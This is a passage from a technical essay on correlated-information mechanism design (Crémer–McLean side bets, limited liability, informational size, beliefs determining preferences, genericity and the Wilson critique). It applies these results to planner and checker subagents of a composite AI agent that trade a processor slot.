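| 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.5 | 0 |
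| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0 |

At $q = 0.51$, full extraction requires a buyer that values the slot at 1 to risk losing 50. If the mechanism only has to break even, the buyer risks losing 5.7, which is still more than three times the two parties' combined expected gains. At $q = 0.55$, the buyer risks losing only 0.69 under the same break-even condition.

No other design can reduce these losses. If a low-value buyer can lose at most $L$ in any outcome, a broker can recover at most $L(2q-1)/q$ from a high-value buyer. With losses capped at 1, full extraction requires $q$ to be at least 0.81, but efficient trade requires only about 0.54. A cap of 5 lowers the threshold for efficient trade to 0.511, and a cap of 10 to 0.506.

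Below the threshold, capped bets still help a little. At $q = 0.51$ with a cap of 1, the parties can trade with probability 0.87 when their levels match, compared with 0.84 without bets. They lose 3.8 percent of the possible gains instead of 4.6 percent.

The broker also needs reserves, because under full extraction at $q = 0.51$ it pays out about 47 more than it receives whenever the two levels match, which is roughly half the time. It recovers the money by collecting 100 when the cost is 4 and the value is 1.

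### What limited liability does to the theorems

Under *limited liability*, no party can lose more than a fixed amount. Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, studied how this limit affects Crémer and McLean's auctions. Amarante (2002), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, summarizes the result as showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse.

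Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998), in *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, consider group decisions in general. Suppose no mechanism is efficient, incentive compatible, voluntary and balanced on average when types are independent. They prove that if payments are bounded, this is still true when types are slightly dependent. The benefit usually credited to correlation therefore comes as much from large payments as from correlation. They take this as support for economists who assume independence for simplicity.

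In the running example too, any cap, however high, leaves a range of $q$ just above one half in which efficient trade is impossible. A cap also removes the sudden jump in the broker's profit between $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.501$. At $q = 0.501$ with a cap of 1, the broker can recover only 0.004 of a high-value buyer's rent of about 2.

Later work asks how to design the bets when losses are capped. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, study a principal who hires an agent with a privately known cost and later sees a public signal correlated with that cost. They build on Robert Gary-Bobo and Yossi Spiegel, who looked for the bet most likely to respect a cap $L$. It rewards the agent for one signal and punishes it equally for all the others. If costs are convex in the agent's type $\theta$ and the probability of the rewarded signal is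 increasing and concave in it, the efficient outcome is possible when

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{p(\theta)}{p'(\theta)} \le L \quad \text{for every type } \theta,$$

where $C$ is the agent's cost of producing the efficient output and $p(\theta)$ is the probability of the rewarded signal. The first factor measures the temptation to exaggerate the cost slightly. The second is large when the signal barely depends on the agent's type. The buyer's loss in the running example has the same form, since it is the gain from lying, $4(1-q)$, multiplied by $q/(2q-1)$.

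Spreading the punishment evenly also improves the bets built earlier for belief matrix $A$. The bet for a light planner paid 1 if the checker's task was light, and cost 1 if it was medium and 3 if it was heavy. Charging 1.5 in both the medium and heavy cases halves the light planner's largest loss and still lets it break even on average. A medium planner that takes the bet still loses 1 on average, but a heavy planner loses 1.25 instead of 2.

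Danau and Vinella find that two payment levels may not be enough when there are types in the middle. The bet meant for a middle type has to deter both lower-cost types, who want to exaggerate their costs, and higher-cost types, who find its odds attractive. A third, intermediate payment makes it easier to deter both within the cap. If three payments aren't enough either, the principal has to change how much the agent produces, much as the two subagents give up some trades.

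Large payments may not explain why real sellers avoid these auctions. Amarante quotes Crémer as saying that he would not use one himself and that the puzzle is why. Crémer rejected the usual explanation, that weak correlation makes the payments very high, because sellers use ordinary first-price auctions even when correlation is quite high. The table gives his view some support, since at $q = 0.9$ a bet that removes all rents costs the low-value buyer at most 0.45.

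### Losses and deficits when values share a common level

Two types per party is a very coarse description of a subagent. Satterthwaite and colleagues measured the payments for continuous types, using the model in which each trader's amount is a common level plus independent noise. They extended McAfee and Reny's closed-form mechanism to markets with $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers and compared it with the double auction described earlier. Their mechanism leaves some expected surplus, which they return to the buyers to soften their losses. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, they obtained these figures:

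| Traders on each side | Expected gains from trade | Loss of a buyer who does not trade | Largest possible deficit | Standard deviation of the budget | Buyer's loss per unit of efficiency gained over the auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.87 | 0.84 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 3.90 | 1.03 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 6.08 | 0.32 | 7.98 | 1.40 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 12.46 | 0.27 | 16.20 | 1.96 | 34.1 |

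In any market, half the buyers fail to trade, and each of them loses money. Each one's loss levels off at 0.23 as the market grows, so their total loss keeps increasing.

The largest deficit exceeds the expected gains in every row. It occurs when all buyers have the same value and every seller's cost is lower, which is very unlikely in a large market. The standard deviation is a better measure of the broker's ordinary risk, and it falls from 63 percent of the gains with two traders on each side to 16 percent with sixteen.

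These figures assume that the noise is normally distributed. If very large deviations are common enough, the surplus returned to buyers can cover their losses completely.

One buyer and one seller are worse off than any market in the table, because no surplus is left to return to them. The buyer loses 0.886 whenever they don't trade. Every seller type expects to gain 0.564, so the broker can halve the buyer's loss by charging the seller a flat 0.443 and giving it to the buyer. (This adjustment is a new calculation.) Each party then loses 0.443 when they don't trade, in exchange for a gain of 0.139 in joint efficiency over a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

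Satterthwaite and colleagues also warn about compensating traders too generously. A trader that makes money whenever it fails to trade may bid so that it never trades, then come back to collect again. The mechanism could even attract a "con man" with nothing to sell. A composite agent that pays its subagents for taking part would have the same problem if new subagents could enter freely.

### Why informational smallness is little help to a pair

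Richard McLean, Crémer's co-author, and Andrew Postlewaite respond to the complaint about large payments. They call a party *informationally small* if its information adds little to what the others' information already reveals. *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2002) shows that the conflict between honesty and efficiency becomes arbitrarily small when all parties are informationally small enough. *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2003) applies the idea to auctions where a bidder's value depends partly on what other bidders know.

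A party's informational size measures how much it could distort everyone's beliefs about an unobserved state of the world by misreporting its signal. Suppose every other party reports honestly. The party's informational size is the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, whatever signal it has received, it thinks any false report has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of moving the resulting probabilities by more than $\varepsilon$.

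In their example, three oil prospectors bid for the right to drill on a tract that holds either a lot of oil or a little. Each prospector has a test that indicates which, and reports the result to the auctioneer. The auctioneer uses the three reports to estimate what the tract is worth to each bidder, then runs a second-price auction with those estimates. A prospector with a good result might report a bad one to make the tract look less valuable and lower the price. To discourage this, the auctioneer pays a small reward to everyone whose report agrees with the majority.

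Suppose each test is right 99 percent of the time. If all three results are good, one false report lowers the estimated probability that there is a lot of oil from almost 1 to 0.99, so a prospector gains very little by lying. It receives the reward with probability 0.99 if it is honest and 0.03 if it lies, so a small reward is enough to outweigh that gain.

Accurate tests make each prospector informationally small and make its beliefs about the others' results depend strongly on its own result. If the tests were barely better than guessing, each prospector would still be informationally small, but lying would hardly reduce its chance of being in the majority. Small payments are enough only when a prospector's informational size is small relative to how much its beliefs vary with its own result.

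The argument fails with two parties. If two tests that are each 99 percent accurate disagree, the two states are equally likely. A false report therefore moves the probability from almost 1 to 0.5, and there is no majority to show which party lied. More accurate tests don't help, because equally reliable reports cancel out when they disagree.

Making one party better informed can make the other informationally small, but it doesn't solve the problem for the better-informed party. Suppose the planner's test is 99 percent accurate and the checker's is 70 percent accurate. When both results are good, a false report by the checker lowers the probability only from 0.996 to 0.977, so the checker is informationally small. A false report by the planner lowers it to 0.023, so the planner is not.

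Informational size covers only information about the common state, not information that affects a party's own value alone, such as a prospector's cost of extraction. McLean and Postlewaite use a second-price auction for that private part, and the bidders keep the rents it gives them. The seller in an auction can accept a lower price, but in bilateral trade the gains from trade may be too small to cover both parties' rents. So small payments can persuade a planner and a checker to reveal how hard their shared problem is and still leave them unable to trade efficiently.

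McLean and Postlewaite (2023), in *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design*, make buyers informationally small by letting their number grow, and don't claim that parties usually are small in this sense. In their example of what can go wrong, three buyers have signals that are 60 percent accurate. A buyer with a good signal is in the majority with probability 0.76 if it is honest and 0.72 if it lies. If the lie makes all three reports bad, the other two buyers put the probability of the good state at about 0.23, although the true signals imply 0.4. When the good state is worth enough more than the bad one, the lower price from lying outweighs the smaller chance of being in the majority.

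Gizatulina and Hellwig (2010), in *Informational smallness and the scope for limiting information rents*, also rely on having many agents. They show that when each agent is informationally small, voluntary mechanisms for funding a public good can be nearly efficient and extract nearly all the surplus. These results could apply to a composite agent with hundreds of subagents that observe the same input, but they offer little for one with only a planner and a checker.

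### Risk aversion and wealth effects

A subagent that can afford to lose a bet may still dislike the risk. Suppose a buyer is slightly risk averse and would pay 0.005 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses one unit. At $q = 0.75$, it would take the full-extraction bet for an extra 0.004. At $q = 0.51$, where it wins 48 or loses 50, it would want about 12 extra, which is seven times the expected gains from trade. The compensation it needs grows with the square of the stake, so even slight risk aversion rules out very large bets.

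Risk aversion and wealth effects can also help, even when the parties' private information is uncorrelated. Garratt and Pycia assume that a party will pay more for the good the wealthier it is. Money is then worth more to whichever party holds the good, which creates gains from trade that do not exist in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model.

Their simplest example applies to credits that are more useful to a subagent when it has a processor slot. A party with $m$ credits has utility $m$ without the slot and $(1+\theta)m$ with it, where $\theta$ is private information. Suppose the seller has 60 credits and the buyer has 40. A lottery gives the slot and all 100 credits to the seller with probability 0.6 and to the buyer with probability 0.4.

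A seller with type $c$ expects $0.6 \times 100(1+c) = 60(1+c)$, the same as before. A buyer with type $v$ expects $40(1+v)$, which is more than its original 40. Neither party reports anything, so neither can lie, and no outcome would be better for both. The budget balances in every outcome, and neither party can lose more credits than it has.

However, the loser loses all its credits. The lottery also ignores which party has the harder task. It still counts as efficient, because efficiency here means only that no alternative would make both parties better off. That is not enough for a designer who wants the slot to go where it is most useful. Garratt and Pycia's general theorem does cover mechanisms that respond to types, if private information has little effect on utilities.

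### Holding a subagent to a lost bet

How much a subagent can lose depends on what it pays with. If it pays in credits, it can lose at most its current balance plus whatever the allocator will lend it. If it pays in compute, large losses may leave it unable to do its task. If it pays in influence over later decisions, it can lose only the influence it has, unless the system allows debts.

A subagent's balance must be large enough to cover a run of losses. Under full extraction at $q = 0.51$, the buyer's bets over 100 meetings have a standard deviation of about 350, twice the parties' expected joint gains. Settling many trades together reduces the risk relative to those gains, but the expected joint gains match one standard deviation only after about 400 independent meetings.

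The bet fails if a subagent can default. Suppose the buyer at $q = 0.51$ receives 48 when it wins but pays at most 1 when it loses. The bet is then worth about 24 to a low-value buyer and 23 to a high-value one, so both take it and the broker loses heavily. The same happens if the designer resets every balance before the subagents have paid their debts. The allocator can prevent default by collecting a deposit of $qS$ before each report, but only subagents that already have that much can take part.

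A subagent might also pay so that it can keep trading. Suppose new levels are drawn at each meeting, and a subagent that refuses to pay can never trade again. Under full extraction, it expects no gain from later meetings, so the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to pay. If the broker only breaks even and the parties share the gains equally, each expects to gain about 0.87 per meeting at $q = 0.51$ and 0.84 at $q = 0.55$. A buyer would then pay a debt of 5.7 if it expected at least seven more meetings, and a debt of 0.69 if it expected one. Leaving subagents part of the gains therefore makes the bets easier to enforce as well as smaller.

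A designer who can make subagents pay their debts may not need bets, because the subagents can agree to the fixed price of 2.5 before they learn their types. At that price, neither can lose more than 1.5, which is less than the break-even bet requires them to risk when $q$ is below about 0.53. If a subagent's type is the difficulty of its current task, the designer can commit it to the price before the task arrives. But if its type is a lasting trait, such as a preference formed in training, it may know its type before anyone can offer it a contract. Bets are most useful in that case, if the designer can still collect what the subagent loses.

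## Private interests that a subagent's beliefs do not reveal

In the running example, side bets work because planners that value the slot at 5 forecast the checker's cost differently from planners that value it at 1. But suppose some planners value the slot at 5 for a reason unrelated to the checker. These planners expect the same reports as planners that value it at 1, so every bet on those reports has the same average payoff for both groups, and a designer cannot use bets to separate the two groups even if it can enforce bets of any size.

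Crémer and McLean's model excludes this case by assumption, as does McAfee and Reny's. In both models, a party's value and its beliefs come from a single private characteristic, and different values almost never go with the same beliefs, so anyone who learns a party's beliefs can work out its value. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004, first circulated in 1998) showed that full extraction depends on this implicit assumption. Economists now say that *beliefs determine preferences* if two types with the same beliefs about the other party always have the same value or cost.

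The reverse need not hold. Amarante points out that two types can have the same value but different beliefs without causing trouble, because they will choose different bets.

### Two values behind one forecast

The figures in this subsection are new calculations. Suppose the planner's task and the checker's task can each be easy or hard, and their difficulties match with probability 0.75. The slot is usually worth 1 to the planner if its task is easy and 5 if it is hard. The checker usually loses 0 by giving up the slot if its task is easy and 4 if it is hard. Each subagent also has a private bias that, with probability 0.1, swaps its usual amount for the other one. For instance, training may have given the planner a preference for processor time that makes the slot worth 5 even when its task is easy. The biases are independent of each other and of both tasks.

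A planner with an easy task thinks the checker's cost is 0 with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, regardless of the planner's own value. The planner now has four types but only two sets of beliefs.

| Planner's task | Planner's value | Share of planners | Probability it assigns to a cost of 0 | Smallest possible rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Easy | 5 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
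| Hard | 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hard | 5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The planners with easy tasks show where the rents come from. Under an efficient rule, a planner with value 1 gets the slot only if the cost is 0. That is worth 0.7 to it on average, so its average payment, including any bets, is at most 0.7. If a planner with value 5 claims a value of 1, it gets the slot with the same probability and, because it makes the same forecasts, expects to pay the same amount. The slot is then worth 3.5 to it on average, so it gains at least 2.8. In general, the rent is at least the difference between the two values times the probability that the lower-value type gets the good.

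The broker's simple prices from the first table leave the parties exactly these rents, so side bets cannot recover any more. Each party's rent averages 0.68, which leaves the broker 0.15 of the expected gains of 1.51.

A designer cannot detect this problem from the joint distribution of costs and values. Here the cost and value levels match with probability $q = 0.66$. If each subagent knew only its own cost or value, and not the difficulty of its task, its beliefs would depend only on that amount and the broker could extract all 1.51. The planner keeps its rent because it also knows why it values the slot. Even with perfect data on past costs and values, a designer has to ask what else the subagents know.

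Efficient trade is still possible in this example because $q$ is 0.66, above the 0.6 at which the broker breaks even with the simple prices. If the biases had probability 0.2 instead, $q$ would fall to 0.59 and the broker would lose money. When difficulties match 90 percent of the time, efficient trade becomes impossible once the probability of the biases exceeds 0.25. Even if the two tasks were always equally difficult, the limit would be about 0.28.

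Rare biases reduce efficiency less than these thresholds suggest. Suppose difficulties match with probability 0.55. A broker could use bets to make trade fully efficient if there were no biases, but even rare biases make this impossible. Some planners with hard tasks then value the slot at only 1, and an efficient mechanism has to offer them terms they will accept. Every planner with a hard task and a value of 5 can take the same terms. The designer can stop offering those terms and give up some gains from trade when a rare type appears. The expected loss shrinks to zero as the biases become rarer.

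### Neeman's public good

Neeman's example is a public good that two agents can pay for together, such as a memory store that both would use. Each values it at 0 or 1, and it costs between 2/3 and 1, so they should buy it if at least one of them values it at 1. If their values are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, no voluntary mechanism that covers its costs on average can ensure that they always do, because each agent prefers to let the other pay. If each agent instead believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other's value matches its own, side bets solve the problem completely.

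Neeman then adds a third type, which has a value of 0 but the beliefs of an agent with a value of 1. A choice between two lotteries still gets the agents to reveal their beliefs at no cost. What happens next depends on how many of them reveal the beliefs that usually go with a high value:

- If neither does, both values are 0 and the agents buy nothing.
- If one does, the mechanism lets that agent decide and pay alone. The other agent's value is 0, so this leads to the efficient decision.
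- If both do, each may have a value of 0 or 1, independently of the other. Each can again try to leave the bill to the other, and the outcome is sometimes inefficient.

The inefficiency disappears as the third type becomes rarer, just as it does with the planner's bias.

The third case illustrates a general lemma that the agents' values are independent of one another once everyone's beliefs are known. Two planner types with the same beliefs assign the same probabilities to everything the other subagents might know. By Bayes' rule, nothing the others know can then be evidence about which of the two types the planner is, so asking them for more detailed reports doesn't help.

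Adding a subagent that knows something about the planner's bias would help, because a biased planner and an unbiased one would then expect different reports from it and no longer have the same beliefs. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information*, an earlier paper by Alia Gizatulina and Martin Hellwig, gives this approach some support. It finds that beliefs typically determine preferences in models with finite-dimensional type spaces, provided that the parties form beliefs about a rich enough set of things and derive those beliefs from their information.

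Neeman also shows that larger groups can do worse. Suppose the public good costs at least a fixed amount per agent and, whatever an agent believes, each possible value the agent could place on the good, including zero, has at least some minimum probability. Then the probability that a voluntary mechanism provides the good tends to zero as the group grows, however strongly the agents' information is correlated. A single report hardly affects the decision in a large group, so most agents can claim a value of zero and pay nothing. McLean and Postlewaite relied on large groups to make each agent's information unimportant, but when interests are hidden, large groups make free-riding easier.

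### How common is the assumption?

When the number of types is fixed, almost every distribution allows full extraction. Economists disagree about what happens when it isn't fixed, and much of the disagreement is about the word "generic", which roughly means "true of almost every case".

Heifetz and Neeman first prove that full extraction requires beliefs to determine preferences. They then consider convex families of priors, in which any mixture of two priors also belongs to the family. They think this is the natural kind of family, because a designer who finds two priors plausible could also be unsure which is right. If one of the two contains types with the same beliefs and different values, so does any mixture that gives it positive weight. The priors under which beliefs determine preferences therefore resemble an edge of a triangle, in that mixing a point on the edge with any point off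 it gives a point off the edge.

Heifetz and Neeman prove that if a convex family of priors contains even one prior under which beliefs do not determine preferences, the priors that allow full extraction form a *shy* subset of that family. Shyness extends zero volume to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where ordinary volume is not available. This doesn't contradict Crémer and McLean's result, which applies to a fixed number of types. A family with a fixed number of types is not convex, because mixing two models with two types per party gives a model with four types per party.

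A model can fail in this sense and still allow almost everything a designer wants. Suppose that in the original running example, $q = 0.75$ with probability 0.99 and $q = 0.5$, the independent case, with probability 0.01. Both subagents know which case they are in, but the broker does not. In the independent case the broker must leave rents of 2, so full extraction fails. These rents average only 0.02 across the mixture, out of gains of about 1.38, so the broker can easily pay for efficient trade. Heifetz and Neeman themselves conjecture that the set of priors that let a designer extract, say, 99 percent of the surplus is not negligible, and neither is the set of priors that don't.

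Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, study one of the families of priors that Heifetz and Neeman studied, those on the *universal type space*, and reach the opposite conclusion, that priors allowing full extraction are topologically generic. This space contains every combination of a party's value, its beliefs about the others' values, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Roughly, any prior has finite models arbitrarily close to it in which Crémer and McLean's mechanisms extract the full surplus, and these mechanisms still extract nearly all of it when the prior changes slightly.

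Both results can be correct because a topologically large set can have zero volume. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be surrounded, for each $n$, by small intervals whose total length is at most $1/n$. The points covered for every $n$ form a topologically generic set with zero total length. The two kinds of prior are also closely intermingled. Neeman reports an argument in which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris take any model where beliefs determine preferences and, with a tiny probability, replace each type's value with a random one. The new model can be as close to the old one as desired, but beliefs no longer determine preferences. The planner's bias changes the running example in the same way.

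Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, argued that full extraction is generically impossible even without mixing models, as long as the number of types can vary, which would have removed the main objection to Heifetz and Neeman's result. But according to Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, Chen and Xiong showed in 2011 that Barelli's analysis contained an error.

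Gizatulina and Hellwig study the functions that assign a value and a set of beliefs to each type. For a given type space with a continuum of types, they prove that typical continuous functions satisfy a slightly weaker version of the McAfee–Reny condition, which still allows nearly full extraction. Their proof resembles the argument that a piece of string in a large room rarely touches itself, and that a small nudge separates it if it does. Beliefs about a continuum of types have infinitely many dimensions, which leaves plenty of room to separate the beliefs of different types. The proof must also show that no type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs. Unlike Chen and Xiong's, their approach also covers public goods from which nobody can be excluded.

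They acknowledge that such results are very sensitive to the topology. They also agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice, but they think this is because designers don't know the parties' beliefs precisely enough.

None of these theorems establishes whether a particular planner's or checker's beliefs reveal its private interests. The pair's joint distribution comes from how someone built and trained the two subagents, not from a random draw from the universal type space. If the planner's liking for processor time is independent of everything the checker can observe, the planner's forecasts do not reveal that liking, even if such independence is unusual among all possible models.

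A topologically typical model may also require very large bets. Suppose a biased planner with an easy task assigns a probability of 0.701 to a cost of 0, while an unbiased one assigns 0.7. Beliefs now determine preferences, but removing the biased planner's rent of about 2.8 requires a bet on the checker's cost whose payoffs differ by about 2,800 between the two outcomes. An unbiased planner, to which the slot is worth 1, would lose about 840 with probability 0.7. If the pair has too few credits for such a bet, the difference between the two forecasts is of no practical use.

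Neeman's closing remark, that economists and decision theorists have traditionally treated beliefs and preferences as products of separate processes, seems the better guide here. If a subagent's goals and beliefs also come from separate processes, the designer needs a specific reason to expect one to reveal the other.

### Independence classes

A subagent's beliefs may reveal only part of its private interest. d'Aspremont and Crémer (2024), in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*, study such cases by sorting each agent's types into *independence classes*, each containing all the types that hold the same beliefs about the other agents. The planner in the table above has two classes, one for easy tasks and one for hard tasks, with two types in each. If all types are independent, each agent has a single class. At the other extreme, every class contains only one type.

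The mechanism then needs two kinds of payment. One kind is a side bet on the other agents' classes, in which an agent that claims the wrong class loses money on average and an honest agent breaks even. Every type in a class faces the same bets, so the designer can make them as large as necessary without affecting what an agent says about its value within the class.

The second kind of payment gives each agent a reason to report truthfully which type in its class it is. The agent receives an amount equal to what the others can expect to gain given its report, so it takes their interests into account. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed this method for independent types in the 1970s, and it works here because types in the same class hold the same beliefs.

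d'Aspremont and Crémer state separate conditions for compulsory and voluntary participation. If the designer can compel participation, there must be payments among the agents that sum to zero in every outcome and make reporting the true class strictly best. This condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee every decision rule that is efficient within classes, meaning that it picks the best of the options it ever uses for a given combination of classes. The rule doesn't have to be efficient overall. For example, a designer could always give the slot to the planner when the planner's task is hard and the checker's is easy, whatever their biases.

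Voluntary participation adds two requirements. The payments from the bets that reveal the classes must average zero for every honest agent, and the expected surplus must be large enough to cover its variation within classes. A class's variation is the average of the group's expected surplus given each type in the class, minus the lowest of these amounts. The amount to cover is this variation averaged over each agent's classes and summed over all agents. If every class has only one type, there is no variation to cover. If there is only one class, the bets have nothing to reveal, but the surplus must cover the full variation, as it does when types are independent. Smaller classes make the surplus requirement easier to meet and the requirement on the bets harder.

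These two requirements are sufficient but not necessary for voluntary, efficient trade. In the example with biases of 0.1, the variation is 1.01 each for the planner and the checker. The total of 2.02 exceeds the gains of 1.51, even before adding a third agent, so the theorem does not guarantee such trade. A broker using simple prices can still make trade efficient and keep 0.15. When there are only a few possible values, those prices leave smaller rents than the payments in the proof.

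The theorems assume at least three agents. With two correlated agents, payments that sum to zero cannot make every lie about beliefs costly, for the same reason that the seller could not take the buyer's bet. A planner and a checker that each have more than one class would therefore need a broker or a suitable third subagent to run the bets, which would still reveal only the classes.

They also show that merging two types that hold the same beliefs, or splitting one type into two such types, doesn't affect whether the conditions on beliefs hold. A designer can therefore merge all identical rows of a belief matrix before looking for bets, and then calculate the rents within each merged group.

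### Contracts that depend only on costs and values

Even when beliefs determine preferences, a contract's payments may depend on too little of what the parties believe. A party's type includes both its forecast of the other's cost or value and its *higher-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about the other's beliefs. Amarante shows that if payments cannot depend on beliefs of every order, full extraction can fail even when the Crémer–McLean condition holds.

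For example, suppose two planner types both think the checker's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 4. One has a value of 1 and expects the checker to be confident about the planner's value. The other has a value of 5 and expects the checker to be unsure. Because their full beliefs differ, a bet on the checker's reported confidence can separate them, even though a bet on its cost cannot.

Amarante applies this to auctions in which payments depend only on the bids, as they do in most familiar auctions. The designer must then test the Crémer–McLean condition using only each type's forecast of the other party's value. If there are only two possible values, each forecast is a single number, so at most two types can pass. Amarante's more general claim, that each party can have only one type per value, is too strong, because with three values the four types at the corners of the parallelogram described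 earlier all pass.

Two subagents that each bid for processor time with a single number are in the same position as Amarante's bidders. To use the rest of their beliefs, the designer would have to ask them for forecasts as well as amounts, and make each subagent's payment depend on the other's forecasts.

### What to look for in a subagent

To find hidden interests, hold fixed everything a subagent knows about the shared problem and about the other subagents. Then change one thing it might privately care about. If its value changes but its forecast of every report the others could make stays the same, no side bet can recover the resulting rent. Several things could have this effect:

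- **A goal or taste from training.** The planner may like processor time for its own sake, or dislike having its plans checked. This stays hidden if nothing the checker knows is correlated with it.
- **Luck on the current task.** The planner may find a good plan on its first attempt at a hard problem, so that more time is worth little to it. If its search is random, the checker's experience says nothing about this.
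- **Another use for the slot.** The planner may want the time for a project that has nothing to do with the checker's work.
- **The value of credits.** A subagent that has plenty of credits, or little to spend them on, will pay more for the same benefit.
- **A fallback.** The planner may have a stored answer that it can use if it doesn't get the slot.
- **Interest in later decisions.** If subagents pay with future influence, a subagent that cares little about later decisions will give up more of it.

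Each of these interests matters only if it changes the subagent's value significantly and occurs reasonably often. The designer can calculate the smallest possible rents for types with the same forecasts, as in the example of the biased planner. If these rents, averaged over all types and summed over both subagents, exceed the expected gains from trade, side bets cannot make trade efficient. The designer must then find someone who knows about the hidden interest, subsidize the trade, or stop serving some of the rarer types.

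## When the distribution is estimated or the subagents can manipulate it

The side bets in the running example use the exact match probability $q$. In practice, a designer would have to estimate $q$, probably from records of past meetings, and the two subagents might gain from distorting the estimate. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that mechanisms should rely as little as possible on such details of the distribution, because these details are hard or impossible to learn. This argument is known as the *Wilson critique*, and it is often made against Crémer and McLean's side bets.

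### What a small error costs

The calculations in this subsection are new. Suppose the designer believes the match probability is $\hat q$ when it is really $q$. The bet attached to a report of 1 pays the buyer $(1-\hat q)S$ if the seller's cost is 0 and charges it $\hat q S$ if the cost is 4. A buyer whose value really is 1 then expects to lose

$$(1-q)\,\hat q S - q\,(1-\hat q)S = (\hat q - q)\,S.$$

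Under full extraction at $\hat q = 0.51$, the scale $S$ is 98, so an error of 0.01 costs the honest buyer 0.98, more than half the gains from trade. At $\hat q = 0.75$, the scale is 2 and the same error costs 0.02.

Overestimating the correlation is worse than underestimating it. If the designer believes it is 0.51 and the true value is 0.5, buyers with a value of 1 stay out. Buyers with a value of 5 would also gain by lying to an honest seller, because a false report costs them 0.98 on the bet but saves them 2 on the price. If the true value is 0.52, everyone takes part and reports honestly. The broker gives away an average of 0.98 per meeting but keeps the remaining 0.74 of the gains.

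If both subagents know $q$, the designer could ask them for it and cancel the trade if their answers differ. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, but so are some matching false answers. For example, if $q$ is 0.75 and both answer 0.7, low-value buyers and high-cost sellers each gain 0.15 on average, and no other type loses.

### Letting samples set the payments

*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) studies an auctioneer who has a finite list of candidate distributions, one of which is true, and can draw samples from the true one. Each sample is a complete set of the parties' values. For the planner and the checker, a sample could be a past meeting whose true cost and value the designer established afterwards.

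Fu and colleagues show that an auctioneer who uses the samples to pick the right candidate, and then runs the auction designed for it, can need a very large number of samples. In their example, two bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ the higher value always goes to bidder 1 under one candidate and to bidder 2 under the other. Telling the two candidates apart is like telling which way a slightly biased coin leans, so it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. An auctioneer who can't tell them apart, and whose payments don't depend on the samples, cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the available revenue under both.

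Their solution doesn't try to identify the distribution. The auctioneer runs a second-price auction and then charges each bidder a fee that depends on the other bidders' reports and on the samples. The designer chooses the fees so that, under every candidate, each type expects to pay exactly its rent. If there are $m$ candidates and they span a linear space of dimension $d$, the auctioneer needs

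$$k = m - d + 1$$

samples. Every candidate must satisfy the stricter condition for dominant strategies, that each bidder's belief rows are linearly independent. In the two-bidder example, one sample is enough. Fu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, fewer than $k$ samples will not do.

More samples help because they can make the candidates' lists of probabilities linearly independent. Three candidates on a line have linearly dependent lists for a single draw. The probabilities for two draws involve squares and products, which make the lists linearly independent if the three candidates are different. Fees that depend on enough draws can therefore be set separately for each candidate.

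In the running example, every distribution is a mixture of $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. The dimension is therefore 2, and $m$ candidates need $m - 1$ samples. Suppose $q$ is either 0.6 or 0.8. One past meeting then suffices, and only whether its two levels matched is relevant. Every buyer pays the simple prices from the first table plus the following fee. (The figures are new calculations.)

| Seller's cost | Levels matched in the sample | Levels differed in the sample |
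|---|---|---|
| 0 | pays 2.67 | receives 12 |
| 4 | receives 2.67 | pays 16 |

If $q$ is 0.6, a low-value buyer expects to pay nothing and a high-value buyer expects to pay 1.6. If $q$ is 0.8, they expect to pay 0 and 0.8 under the same fees. In both cases, each buyer's expected payment equals its rent. The designer never learns which candidate is true. *Elicitability* notes that Fu and colleagues use the samples to set payments rather than to draw statistical inferences.

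The fees are larger than a designer who knew $q$ would need. At $q = 0.6$, the buyer could lose 16 under these fees, compared with 4.8 on a bet designed for that value. The fees also fail when $q$ lies between the candidate values. If $q$ is 0.7, a high-value buyer has a rent of 1.2 but expects to pay 1.53, so it stays out.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the auctioneer's precise knowledge of the distribution may not be the main reason full extraction looks unrealistic. They suggest criticizing two other assumptions instead, that the parties themselves know the distribution exactly and that they accept bets they may lose. The argument is convincing if the true distribution is on the list, but a designer who estimates $q$ from data normally ends up with a range of values rather than a short list.

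### Designing for a range of distributions

In *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo tested how well Crémer and McLean's result holds when the seller's knowledge is imperfect. In a later paper, from 2016, Albert and colleagues report that even slight uncertainty about a bidder's beliefs can make the best mechanism perform no better than a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

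Albert, Conitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, consider a seller who has a point estimate of the distribution and a set of distributions around it, like a confidence interval, that contains the true distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$. An *ε-robust* mechanism is voluntary and incentive compatible for every distribution in the set, and the seller picks the one that earns the most under the point estimate. If the set has a simple enough shape, a computer can find this mechanism in time polynomial in the numbers of types and signals.

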